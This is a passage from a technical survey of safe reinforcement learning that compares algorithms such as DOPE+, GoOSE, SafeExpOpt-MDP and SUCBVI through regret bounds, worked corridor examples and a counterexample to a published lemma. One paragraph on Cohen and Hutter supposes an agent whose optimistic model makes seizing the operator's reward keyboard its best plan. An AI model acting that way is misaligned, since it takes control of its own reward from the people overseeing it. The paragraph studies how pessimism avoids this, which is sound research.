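$$\bar c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \beta^l(s,a) + H\,\bar\beta^p(s,a)$$

The first addition covers errors in the cost estimate. The second covers errors in the move probabilities, and it contains the factor $H$ because a wrong prediction of the next state can change the cost of the rest of the episode by up to $H$. Together, the additions keep the policy within budget, but they most heavily penalize the actions the agent has rarely tried.

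DOPE counteracts the penalty by giving rarely tried actions a bonus in the objective and by planning with the most favourable move probabilities that the data allow. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses only the bonus. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, it fell back on the baseline policy for long periods and its regret kept growing linearly.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found a small error in DOPE's analysis. The proof requires that the penalty never increase from one episode to the next, but it can increase when the agent sees an unexpected transition. They fix this with a slightly larger penalty that can only decrease. Their algorithm, DOPE+, also improves the dependence on $H$. DOPE assumes that every error about the next state could change the remaining cost by up to $H$, while DOPE+ uses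 the variance of the remaining cost, which can't be at its maximum at every step of an episode. The main coefficient of the penalty changes from $2H$ to $8\sqrt{H}$, which is smaller when episodes are longer than 16 steps.

The following table leaves out constants and logarithms. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.

| Algorithm | What the limit applies to | What the agent knows to be safe | Regret |
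|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI | Cost of each step | One action in every state | $\kappa H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$ |
| OptPess-LP | Expected cost of each episode | One policy | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/\,G$ |
| DOPE | Expected cost of each episode | One policy | $H^3 S\sqrt{AK}\,/\,G$ |
| DOPE+ | Expected cost of each episode | One policy | $H^{2.5} S\sqrt{AK}\,/\,G$ |

Since $\kappa$ is roughly $2H$ divided by the safety gap $G$, all four bounds are inversely proportional to the gap. Even without a constraint, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. If $G$ is comparable to $H$, DOPE+'s bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ of this limit. For $H = 10$, $S = 25$ and $G = 1$, their ratio is 50. The limit comes from problems in which the constraint has no effect, so it doesn't show whether a small gap must increase regret this much.

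The improvement in DOPE+ also takes a very long time to appear. Its penalty includes the term $10^4H^2S^2\log^2(HSAK/\delta)$ divided by the number of visits. With five states, three actions, ten steps per episode and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty for an action takes more than 20 billion episodes to fall below 1, the maximum cost of a single step.

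## Using optimistic value to choose what to certify and when to stop

SafeMDP tries to certify every state it can, even those that no good policy would use, such as the low-reward branch to the left of cell 1. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) shows the same waste in a problem where measuring an option requires no travel. StageOpt, a successor of SafeOpt, keeps measuring options at the edge of the safe region even after establishing that the best option is safe.

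An upper bound on value can reduce this waste. During exploration, it shows which uncertified states could improve the agent's plan. If it later shows that none of them could, the agent can stop.

### Comparing values with and without the uncertified states

Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, measure the worth of exploration by solving two planning problems. In the optimistic one, every state that the agent has neither certified nor ruled out counts as safe. In the pessimistic one, all these states count as unsafe. Both add a bonus to uncertain rewards, so they differ only in how they treat safety. Let $\hat J$ and $\bar J$ be the two value functions. Their algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, moves to the certified neighbour $s'$ with the highest

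$$\bar J(s') + \eta\left[\hat J(s') - \bar J(s')\right]$$

The weight $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.5 in the experiments. The bracketed term is large where uncertified states could add a lot of reward. In the corridor with the branch, the branch's uncertified cells add nothing to $\hat J$, so the agent has no reason to go there.

The rule can also hold the agent in a bad place, because SafeExpOpt-MDP rules out a state only if an upper bound proves it unsafe. In the corridor where cell 4 pays nothing, this again keeps cell 5 attractive. Once the agent knows the rewards of cells 1 to 4, the values are:

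| | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat J$ (cell 5 counts as safe) | 9 | 10 |
| $\bar J$ (cell 5 counts as unsafe) | 3 | 3 |
| Score with $\eta = 0.5$ | 6 | 6.5 |

For any positive $\eta$, the agent therefore waits in cell 4 instead of earning 0.3 per step in cell 3.

Wachi and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out. They prove that the weighted average of $\hat J$ and $\bar J$ is close to the same average of the two problems' optimal values. In the example, the two averages are equal if the reward in cell 5 is 1, so the theorem holds with zero error. But the agent follows neither of the two optimal policies, and the theorem doesn't bound the reward it collects.

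In 100 simulations on random 30 × 30 grids, SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 77% of what an agent with full knowledge earned, and explored 7.4% of the grid. SafeMDP earned 70% and explored 10.6%. Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which gives every unvisited state the same bonus, earned 74%. If the spreads in the results are standard deviations over the 100 runs, SafeExpOpt-MDP's lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

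The advantage is clearer on maps of Mars, where the reward was 1 inside a region of scientific interest and 0 elsewhere. On the larger of two maps, SafeExpOpt-MDP collected a total reward of 67, Moldovan and Abbeel's method 45 and SafeMDP 0. An agent that knew the safety function in advance collected 78, and one that also knew the rewards collected 458. Most of SafeExpOpt-MDP's shortfall from 458 therefore came from not knowing where the reward was. Until the rover found the region, all directions looked equally good, so it chose at random.

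### Certifying what lies on the way to a goal

Turchetta and colleagues start from a specific goal. Their algorithm, GoOSE (for "goal-oriented safe exploration"), is an add-on to any method that ignores safety, which they call the oracle. The oracle proposes a state to visit, and GoOSE finds out whether the agent can go there:

1. The oracle picks a goal from the possible set.
2. If the goal is in the certified set, the agent goes there and the oracle receives the measurement.
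3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states of the possible set by a priority, such as how cheaply a path from them could reach the goal.
4. It finds the highest-ranked state that a single certified state could certify, if that certified state's true score were as high as its upper bound. Certified states with widths of at most $\varepsilon$ don't count, because the agent already knows them well enough.
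5. Among the certified states that could do this, the agent measures the widest. GoOSE then updates both sets.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the goal joins the certified set or leaves the possible set. If it leaves, the oracle picks a new goal.

If every state has the same priority, the rule reduces to SafeMDP's. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes GoOSE as a response to SafeOpt's "undirected" expansion.

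Suppose the agent in the corridor knows the rewards of cells 1 and 2, and the oracle proposes the nearest cell with the highest possible reward. The agent breaks the initial tie between cells 1 and 2 by measuring cell 2.

| Goal | Cell measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 2 | Cell 3 joins the certified set; the agent enters and finds a reward of 0.3 |
| Cell 4 | 3 | Cell 4 joins the certified set; the agent enters and finds a reward of 0.8 |
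| Cell 5 | 4 | Cell 5 leaves the possible set |
| Cell 4 | none | The agent stays |

If the branch is there too, the agent never enters it, because no goal lies in that direction.

The search always ends because of how GoOSE defines the possible set. In each round it starts from the certified set and adds every state $s$ for which some state $s'$ already in the collection satisfies

$$u_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') - \varepsilon \ge h$$

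The computation of the possible set also requires a safe way in and out of each state, and it repeats until nothing changes. Suppose no certified state whose bounds are more than $\varepsilon$ apart could certify anything new. Every other certified state $s'$ has $u_t(s') - \varepsilon \le l_t(s')$, so any state it could add would already pass the safety test. The possible set then contains nothing beyond the certified set, and the goal drops out of the possible set. The reference set remains inside the possible set throughout, because correct upper bounds satisfy $u_t(s') - \varepsilon \ge g(s') - \varepsilon$.

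GoOSE also certifies faster than SafeMDP when the agent has lower bounds for states it hasn't visited, as it does with a Gaussian process. Suppose the lower bound at each cell in a row of $m$ cells is high enough to certify the next cell. SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds to certify the row because it adds one layer per round, while GoOSE repeats the expansion within a round and needs only one round.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe with high probability for any choice of priorities. The worst-case number of safety measurements has the same form as for SafeMDP, but GoOSE makes that many only if the oracle's goals require it. They add a corollary that any deterministic oracle ends up with the same decisions as if it had known the safe set from the start. This holds for an oracle that picks the highest score, if the scores don't depend on which other states are available and there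 are no ties, but it doesn't hold for every deterministic oracle. For example, suppose an oracle always picks the middle cell of the set it receives, or the lower of the two middle cells if the number is even. Given a possible set of cells 1 to 5, it picks cell 3, which GoOSE certifies and visits. Given the safe set, cells 1 to 4, from the start, it would have picked cell 2.

In 64 simulated rover missions on Mars terrain, GoOSE needed 30% as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to its target, and SafeExpOpt-MDP needed 38%. But GoOSE's route cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's, while SafeExpOpt-MDP's was only 0.7%. GoOSE picks measurements that are informative about the goal even if they are far from the agent, which is a serious weakness for a rover because driving may well cost more than measuring. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving lower priority to states far from the agent.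 SafeExpOpt-MDP can't guarantee that it will find a path when one exists, and it took about 14 times as long to compute each step.

A successor, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), keeps the goal but drops the assumption that moves are deterministic. The robot can skid, with known probabilities for where it ends up. In the version for a finite set of states, a state qualifies only if the robot can reach it and return without any possible skid taking it outside the safe states. If a move right from cell 3 had a 5% chance of ending in cell 5, cell 4 would no longer qualify, although it is safe itself, and the optimal value from cell 2 would fall from 7.5 to 3.

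### Waiting at the border

SPO-LF's agent often stays where it is when the next state in its plan isn't certified, and a small change to its corridor shows why.

Change the slope of cell 4 in the SPO-LF corridor from 2.4 to 2.7, so that its safety score is 0.3. The agent has visited cells 1, 2 and 3 once each and is in cell 3. It has not yet certified cell 4, and as far as it knows, cells 4 and 5 could both pay 1. The optimistic value of cell 3 is therefore 10. Since the agent can't enter cell 4, it compares the moves it has:

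- Staying in cell 3 is worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.3$.
- Going back to cell 2 is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times 9.3 = 8.47$.

Staying delays the planned move to cell 4 by one step and going back delays it by two, so the agent stays. The comparison is the same in the next round.

Waiting is a problem because it never certifies cell 4. The agent has to extrapolate from gentle slopes to a steep one, and more measurements of cell 3 alone don't determine how fast safety falls with slope. However long the agent waits, the interval for cell 4 extends more than 0.37 on each side of 0.3, so its lower end stays below 0. The agent needs more measurements of the flatter cells, but its reward plan gives it no reason to visit them.

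Another defect of the rule as printed is that it compares certified neighbours by $J(s')$ alone, which leaves out the reward of $s'$. In the original corridor with all rewards known and cell 5 ruled out, $J(3)$ and $J(4)$ are both 8, so an agent in cell 3 could stay there and earn 0.3 per step instead of moving to cell 4 and earning 0.8. The comparison should use $U(s') + \gamma J(s')$, as in the example above. The rule of SafeExpOpt-MDP has the same defect.

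Wachi and colleagues respond to the waiting with event-triggered safe expansion. The trigger is that the neighbour with the highest optimistic value isn't certified. The agent then sets reward aside and plans inside the certified set to collect as much uncertainty as possible:

$$\bar J(s) = \max_{s' \in X_t^-}\left[\,\|\phi_{s'}\|_{W_t^{-1}} + \gamma \bar J(s')\right]$$

The norm is the one used in SPO-LF's confidence intervals, and it is large for states with unfamiliar features. This $\bar J$ is unrelated to the pessimistic value of SafeExpOpt-MDP. When the agent reaches the most uncertain certified state, it returns to its reward plan.

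In the example, after the agent measures cell 3 a second time, cell 1 becomes the most uncertain certified cell, so the agent turns back. It keeps walking between the two ends and certifies cell 4 on its third trip, after about 20 measurements in total.

The expansion step doesn't depend on which state is blocked. If the certified set also contained a patch of flat, rough ground, the agent might go there first because the patch's features were the most unusual, even if roughness made no difference to cell 4. GoOSE avoids this by first choosing a state to certify and then choosing the measurement that could certify it. One could combine the two methods by keeping SPO-LF's intervals and choosing measurements that could certify the blocked state.

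### Stopping before the certified set is complete

SNO-MDP, which certifies first and plans afterwards, ordinarily explores until no certified state that could expand the set has a wide safety interval. Wachi and Sui add a test, ES² (for "early stopping of exploration of safety"), that can end the first phase sooner. After each measurement, the agent solves a planning problem over the whole possible set, with the rewards

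$$r'(s) = \begin{cases} \text{lower bound on } r(s) & \text{if } s \in X_t^- \\ \text{upper bound on } r(s) & \text{if } s \in X_t^+ \setminus X_t^- \end{cases}$$

These rewards favour leaving the certified set. Let $Y_t$ contain the next states that the optimal policy for $r'$ chooses from all certified states. If $Y_t$ lies inside the certified set, exploration ends. In the second phase the agent plans with upper bounds on reward, as before, but only over $Y_t$.

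#### A weaker test that stops sooner

ES² assumes that every state in the possible set will turn out to be safe, so it may continue exploring because of a state that is very unlikely to be. Wachi and Sui therefore propose a practical variant, P-ES², which multiplies by the probability $p(s')$ that the next state is safe:

$$V(s) = \max_{s' \in X_t^+} \; p(s')\left[\,r'(s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

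With probability $1 - p(s')$, the agent falls into an imaginary state where it never earns reward again. The paper states that this variant has no near-optimality guarantee, though it earned slightly more than ES² in the paper's Mars simulation.

The formula applies the probability of safety again at every step, even when the agent stays in the same cell. Suppose the agent is in cell 3, which has a known reward of 0.3, and cell 4 has an estimated 70% chance of being safe. Staying in cell 3 is worth 3. A plan to stay in cell 4, where the reward could be 1, is worth only $0.7/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.7) \approx 1.9$. If the probability were applied only once, the plan would be worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. Visiting cell 4 once and then returning to cell 3 is worth $0.7\,(1 + 0.9 \times 3) \approx 2.6$, which is also less than 3. P-ES² therefore stops, and the agent stays in cell 3 for a value of 3 when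 it could have had 8. The real agent wouldn't face the 30% risk in the formula, because it would certify cell 4 before entering.

#### A counterexample to the proof for ES²

ES² is supposed to preserve near-optimality. Wachi and Sui base this claim on their Lemma 8, which states that once the test stops exploration, the optimistic value over $Y_t$ is at least $V^*$ at every certified state. The following counterexample, which is not from their paper, shows that the lemma is false.

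In an example with three cells, A, B and C, the agent can move from any cell to any other or stay where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. A and B are certified and belong to the reference set.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | certified | certified | uncertified |
| True reward | 0.1 | 1 | at most 0.05 |
| Bounds on reward | exactly 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Reward in the test, $r'$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

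In the test, A has the highest reward, so the best policy from every cell is to go to A and stay. This makes $Y_t$ = {A}, which lies inside the certified set, so exploration ends. The agent then plans only over A, and its optimistic value is $J(A) = 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. The optimal policy moves to B and stays there, which gives $V^*(A) = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. $J(A)$ is therefore 9 too low, and the agent stays in A permanently.

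Every upper bound on reward is correct here, but the optimism proof also requires the agent to plan over a set containing the reference set, and $Y_t$ lacks B. In the proof of Lemma 8, Wachi and Sui wrongly replace a maximum over $X_t^+$ with a maximum over $Y_t$. They justify this by the definition of $Y_t$ and its inclusion in the certified set. But $Y_t$ contains the states that are best under the test rewards $r'$, while the maximum concerns the true rewards. From A, the maximum over all three cells is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and the maximum over $Y_t$ is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.1$. This step equates the two numbers. The proof that ES² preserves near-optimality uses Lemma 8 in its last step, so it is also invalid.

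Planning over the whole certified set would solve the problem in this example, since $J(A)$ would then be 10, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose C is a slope that the agent can descend from A to B but not climb, and the only other route between A and B is a certified detour through 19 cells with no reward. The test still stops, because it treats B's reward as zero and staying in A looks best. An agent that then plans over the certified set takes the detour, for a value of $0.9^{19} \times 10 \approx 1.35$. If C is safe and has a reward of 0.05, the route through it is worth $0.05 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.05$. The test undervalues this route because it applies the lower bound on B's reward to a plan that leaves the certified set and comes back.

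### A sound stopping test

A sound stopping test has to overestimate the value of every policy that leaves the certified set and underestimate the value of the policies that stay. The agent can stop when the optimistic value of every policy that leaves is at most the pessimistic value of the best policy that stays.

A policy could spend a long time inside the certified set before leaving, and would collect rewards there that a staying policy could collect too. It is therefore enough to compare the two at the moment of leaving. Let $P(s)$ be the best value of a plan inside the certified set, computed with lower bounds on reward, and let $J^+(s)$ be the best value of a plan over the possible set, computed with upper bounds. The agent stops if every certified state $s$ satisfies

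$$\max_{s' \in X_t^+ \setminus X_t^-} \left[\,U(s') + \gamma J^+(s')\right] \le P(s)$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states one move from $s$. A certified state with no such neighbour passes automatically.

Suppose an optimal policy first leaves the certified set from $s$. Because the possible set contains the reference set and the reward bounds are correct, the policy earns at most the left-hand side from $s$ onwards, and therefore at most $P(s)$. A plan that stays in the certified set is sure to earn at least $P(s)$, so switching to it at $s$ doesn't reduce the return. At least one optimal policy therefore never leaves, and the optimistic value over the certified set is at least $V^*$, even if that set lacks part of the reference set. If the agent stops when the left-hand side exceeds $P(s)$ by at most $e$, the same argument shows that the loss is at most $e$, plus any loss from uncertain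 rewards inside the certified set.

In the example with three adjacent cells, the test fails because the value of going from A through C to B, 9.05, exceeds $P(A) = 1$, so the agent continues. But the agent doesn't need to certify C. If one visit to B reveals its reward, $P(A)$ rises to 10 and the test passes. A failed test can therefore be a reason to measure rewards inside the certified set before trying to expand it.

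Applied to the original corridor, the test gives these results at the agent's position:

| What the agent has just learned | Agent in | Best plan that leaves, optimistic | Best plan that stays, pessimistic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of cell 3, but not yet its safety score | Cell 3 | 10 | 3 | continue |
| Reward of cell 4, but not yet its safety score | Cell 4 | 10 | 8 | continue |
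| Safety score of cell 4 | Cell 4 | none | 8 | stop |

In the first row, cell 4 is uncertified and could give a reward of 1 per step. In the second row, the agent has certified and entered cell 4, but cell 5 could still be better. The agent then measures cell 4 and finds that it can't certify cell 5, so it has no plans left that go outside the certified cells.

This requires the possible set to contain only states the agent could still certify. If cell 5 never left the set, as happens under the printed formula for $X_t^+$, the comparison would stay at 10 against 8, and the agent would never stop. ES² has this problem in the corridor.

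With the branch of 20 cells attached, the agent can also leave the certified set from cell 1. Stepping into the branch, where the reward is at most 0.1, and then returning to cell 4 is worth at most 5.83, while going directly to cell 4 is worth 6.85. The test passes as soon as the agent has measured cell 4, so the agent skips the 40 steps that SNO-MDP would otherwise have used on the branch.

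## Optimism and pessimism about reward and about safety compared

A "pessimistic" method of safe reinforcement learning may use lower bounds on safety, on reward or on both. The choice for safety is separate from the choice for reward, so there are four combinations of optimism and pessimism.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is in cell 1, has visited cells 1 and 2, and makes a new plan after every step. If it is pessimistic about safety, it enters only certified cells. If it is optimistic about safety, it enters any cell that its measurements haven't shown to be unsafe.

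| Reward | Safety | What the agent does | Value from cell 1 | Unsafe visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | Certifies cells 3 and 4, stays in cell 4 | 6.85 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Stays in cell 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Optimistic | Optimistic | Walks to cell 5, returns to cell 4 | 7.00 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Optimistic | Stays in cell 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

The third agent collects the most reward because it receives 1.0 for the one step it spends in cell 5. This assumes that the rover survives the visit. If cell 5 wrecked the rover, the value would be 1.75.

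### Optimistic reward, pessimistic safety

SNO-MDP, SPO-LF and SLUCB-QVI all use this combination. With high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state, and it can come close to the best value in the reference set. But it needs some knowledge about safety before it starts. Amani and colleagues say their problem requires a known safe action in every state, because the constraint has to hold from the first round. The agent also gives up any reward outside the reference set, even in states that are safe.

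*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete policy that is already safe, such as one trained in a simulator. The expected discounted total cost must not exceed a limit $d$. Before each action, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to an upper bound on the cost of taking that action and following the safe policy afterwards. If the sum reaches $d$, the safe policy takes over.

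SOOPER is optimistic about new behaviour and pessimistic about falling back on the safe policy. When it plans, it ends a simulated run where the safe policy would take over and credits the agent with a lower bound on what that policy would earn from there. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to every step before that point. The agent therefore looks for plans that don't need the safe policy. Wendl and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. The bound on average regret per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$, which restricts how irregular the dynamics can be.

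### Pessimism about both

The pessimist in the corridor stays in cell 1 permanently because it counts the rewards of unvisited cells as 0. With these lower bounds, it values the route to cell 4 at only 0.1 (the reward of cell 2) and staying at 2.0. The route's true value is 6.85.

The case for pessimism depends on where the data come from. Let $V_U^\pi$ and $V_\ell^\pi$ be the values of a policy $\pi$ computed with upper and lower bounds on reward, and let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy. An optimistic agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest $V_U^\pi$. Since $V^* \le V_U^{\pi^*} \le V_U^\pi$, its loss satisfies

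$$V^* - V^\pi \le V_U^\pi - V^\pi$$

A pessimistic agent picks the policy with the highest $V_\ell^\pi$. Since $V^\pi \ge V_\ell^\pi \ge V_\ell^{\pi^*}$, its loss satisfies

$$V^* - V^\pi \le V^* - V_\ell^{\pi^*}$$

When an algorithm uses optimistic value estimates, its loss is bounded by how much it overestimates the value of its own policy, while with pessimistic estimates the loss is bounded by how much it underestimates the value of the optimal policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents the second bound as a general lesson about lower confidence bounds.

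In the corridor, the two limits start out similar. The optimist plans to stay in cell 3, which it values at 9.1 but which is really worth 2.8, so its limit is 6.3. The pessimist's limit is $6.85 - 0.1 = 6.75$. The optimist then walks to cell 3 and corrects its estimate, while the pessimist's limit never changes. An agent that gathers its own data can always reduce uncertainty about its own policy by following it.

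#### When the agent can't collect more data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of past data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 trials of 101 options. The best option has a true average reward of 1 and was tried 900 times. The other 100 options each have a true average reward of 0 and were tried once. The noise in each trial's reward has a standard deviation of 1.

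Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the rule that picks the option with the highest lower bound $\bar r_a - b_a$. Here $\bar r_a$ is the average reward in the log, and for $A$ options with $N_a$ trials each,

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $b_a$ is 0.14 for the best option and 4.24 for each of the others. Among 100 worthless options with one trial each, the highest observed reward is typically about 2.5.

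| Rule | Score of the best option | Typical top score among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest upper bound | 1.14 | 6.7 |
| Highest lower bound | 0.86 | −1.7 |

An agent picks the right option only if it chooses by the lower bound. An optimistic agent that could run new trials would soon discover its mistake, but with only a fixed log it keeps choosing a worthless option.

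Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss of the pessimistic rule is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^* \log(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of trials and $C^*$ is 1 divided by the expected share of trials that use the best option. In the example $C^*$ is 1.11 and the limit is 0.40. The proof first bounds the loss by $2b_{a^*}$, twice the penalty of the best option, which is 0.28 here. The remaining factor of $\sqrt{2}$ allows for a log with fewer trials of the best option than expected. The number of bad options matters only through a logarithm.

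The same idea works for MDPs. VI-LCB, an algorithm that Chen and colleagues describe, runs value iteration with a penalty:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\left\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat P_{s,a} V - b(s,a),\; 0 \,\right\}$$

$\hat P_{s,a}$ contains the estimated probabilities of the next state, $V$ is the current value estimate, and the penalty $b(s,a)$ is large for actions that are rare in the data. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, VI-LCB needs on the order of

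$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, apart from logarithms, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. $C^*$ now measures how poorly the data cover what the optimal policy does. A learner that can sample any state and action at will needs the same number with $A$ in place of $C^*$. So a log from a good driver can be worth more than free choice of samples, if the aim is to do well from the usual starting points.

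In the corridor, a pessimistic agent could earn the full 6.85 with a sufficiently long log of drives from cell 1 to cell 4, but only 2.0 with a log that covers just cells 1 and 2. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this drawback of pessimism, in which the policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value is high.

With very many states, the learner has to approximate values with a limited class of functions, and good coverage of the optimal policy may then not be enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove this with a small example in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. The first action leads through one of two large groups of intermediate states to room A or room B. Both rooms offer a final reward of 1. The learner can tell from the data how to get it in room B, but would have to guess between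 two actions in room A. It should therefore go to room B, but it can't easily tell which first action leads there.

The learner can identify the right action from its immediate reward, which is higher by a small amount $\Delta$. Detecting this difference takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. The learner can also match an intermediate state to a second sample that shows which room that state leads to. With $|S|$ states, this takes on the order of $\sqrt{|S|}$ samples. The learner needs the smaller of the two numbers, even though its class contains only four functions, one of them correct. If $\Delta$ is 0.01 and there are 100 million states, both numbers are 10,000, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner that knows the value function almost exactly may still be unable to tell which policy is safe to use. This doesn't contradict the result for VI-LCB, whose sample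 size grows with the number of states.

#### When the reward may hide harm

A separate safety function protects only against dangers that the designer included in it. If the designer forgot one, the safety test doesn't stop the agent, and upper bounds on reward lead it to untried situations. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that has no safety function and relies on pessimism about reward.

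This agent starts with a list of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. It assigns each one a probability and updates the probabilities as it learns. At every step it collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

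Now take any event $E$ that has not happened yet. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with the true environment until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Cohen and Hutter's main theorem implies that the agent causes $E$ for the first time with probability at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the initial probability of that model. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu_E$ predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does, so no observation can count against it. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers, and every plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst case of zero. The agent then does something else or asks for help.

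The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but $E$ must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If $w(\mu_E)$ is $10^{-5}$, limiting the risk to 5% takes $\beta = 0.9999995$.

The theorem applies to harmless novelty as well as catastrophe. Entering cell 3 for the first time is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never do it on its own. Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent is more likely to ask when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own worst case, and it always asks when that worst case is zero. If the mentor drives to cell 3 and the reward there is positive, the data refute the model that predicted zero, and the agent can go there by itself. The mentor provides grounds for believing that a new state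 is acceptable, as the Lipschitz constant does for SafeMDP.

In the limit, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. It can also earn more than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But these results don't bound how long any of this takes. They also require that the true environment is on the agent's list of possible environments, and the calculations are intractable unless that list is very simple. The theorem also doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

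Cohen and Hutter also consider an operator who types the reward into a keyboard. In one model, the reward is the operator's satisfaction, and in another, it is whatever number someone types. Both fit the data. Under the second model, the best plan is to seize the keyboard, and an agent that planned with the most favourable model would try it. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would give this plan the low value it has under the first. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and don't claim that it is conclusive.

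### Optimism about both

Without a seed or regularity, an agent can find out that a state is unsafe only by entering it. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, allow such visits but limit the resulting violations. Each state has a cost $c(s)$ and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats every state as safe at first and marks one as unsafe only when a lower bound on its cost exceeds $\tau$.

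SUCBVI also has to identify traps without knowing in advance where the agent's actions lead. Working backwards from the end of the episode, the algorithm marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has led to a marked state at least once. It then plans with upper bounds on value, using only actions that haven't led to marked states. In a state with no such action, it ignores safety and maximizes reward.

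Xiong and colleagues measure violation by adding up the amounts by which the cost exceeds the threshold over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps:

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\left\{c(s_h^k) - \tau,\, 0\right\}$$

This isn't the number of unsafe visits. A thousand visits to a state that exceeds the threshold by 0.001 add up to a violation of only 1. With $T = HK$ steps in total, they prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, $C(K)$ is at most

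$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$$

If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least $C_{\text{gap}}$, the first term becomes $S/C_{\text{gap}}$, and the total no longer grows with $T$. Dividing the total by $C_{\text{gap}}$ then gives an upper bound on the number of unsafe visits.

The second term comes from transitions the agent hasn't seen before. There can be at most $S^2AH$ of these, and each can affect the rest of an episode. For 25 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, this term is 250,000. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the total violation can't exceed the number of steps, so the bound is uninformative for the first 250,000 steps. In the corridor, the agent knows how it moves, so only the first term would remain.

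No algorithm can avoid the first term in general. Xiong and colleagues show that any algorithm whose expected regret is at most $HK/24$ on every problem must have an expected violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$ on some problem. SLUCB-QVI escapes this bound because its agent starts with a known safe action in every state and can learn about other actions by mixing them with the safe one. The regret of SUCBVI is of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ according to the theorem, although the abstract gives $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$. The theorem's rate matches the regret of the unconstrained algorithm on which SUCBVI builds.

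The same principle applies to bandits. In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022), the learner picks the option with the highest upper bound on reward among those whose lower bound on risk is acceptable. If an option is both unsafe and unrewarding, either fault can rule it out, so the more obvious one limits how often the learner tries it. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) reports very large gains in reward over methods that are pessimistic about safety, with a fairly mild increase in violations. It leaves open whether a learner could start out optimistic about safety, learn quickly, and then make up for the early violations by being pessimistic.

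Such a trade makes sense if violations are small and the agent can recover from them, as when a machine runs slightly too hot, but not if a single violation can be irreversible, as when a rover falls off a cliff.

### Pessimistic reward, optimistic safety

Combining optimism about safety with pessimism about reward has little benefit. In the corridor, the agent is willing to enter every cell, but its pessimistic reward estimates give it no reason to enter a new one. It therefore stays in cell 1 and earns 2.0, gaining nothing from its optimism about safety.

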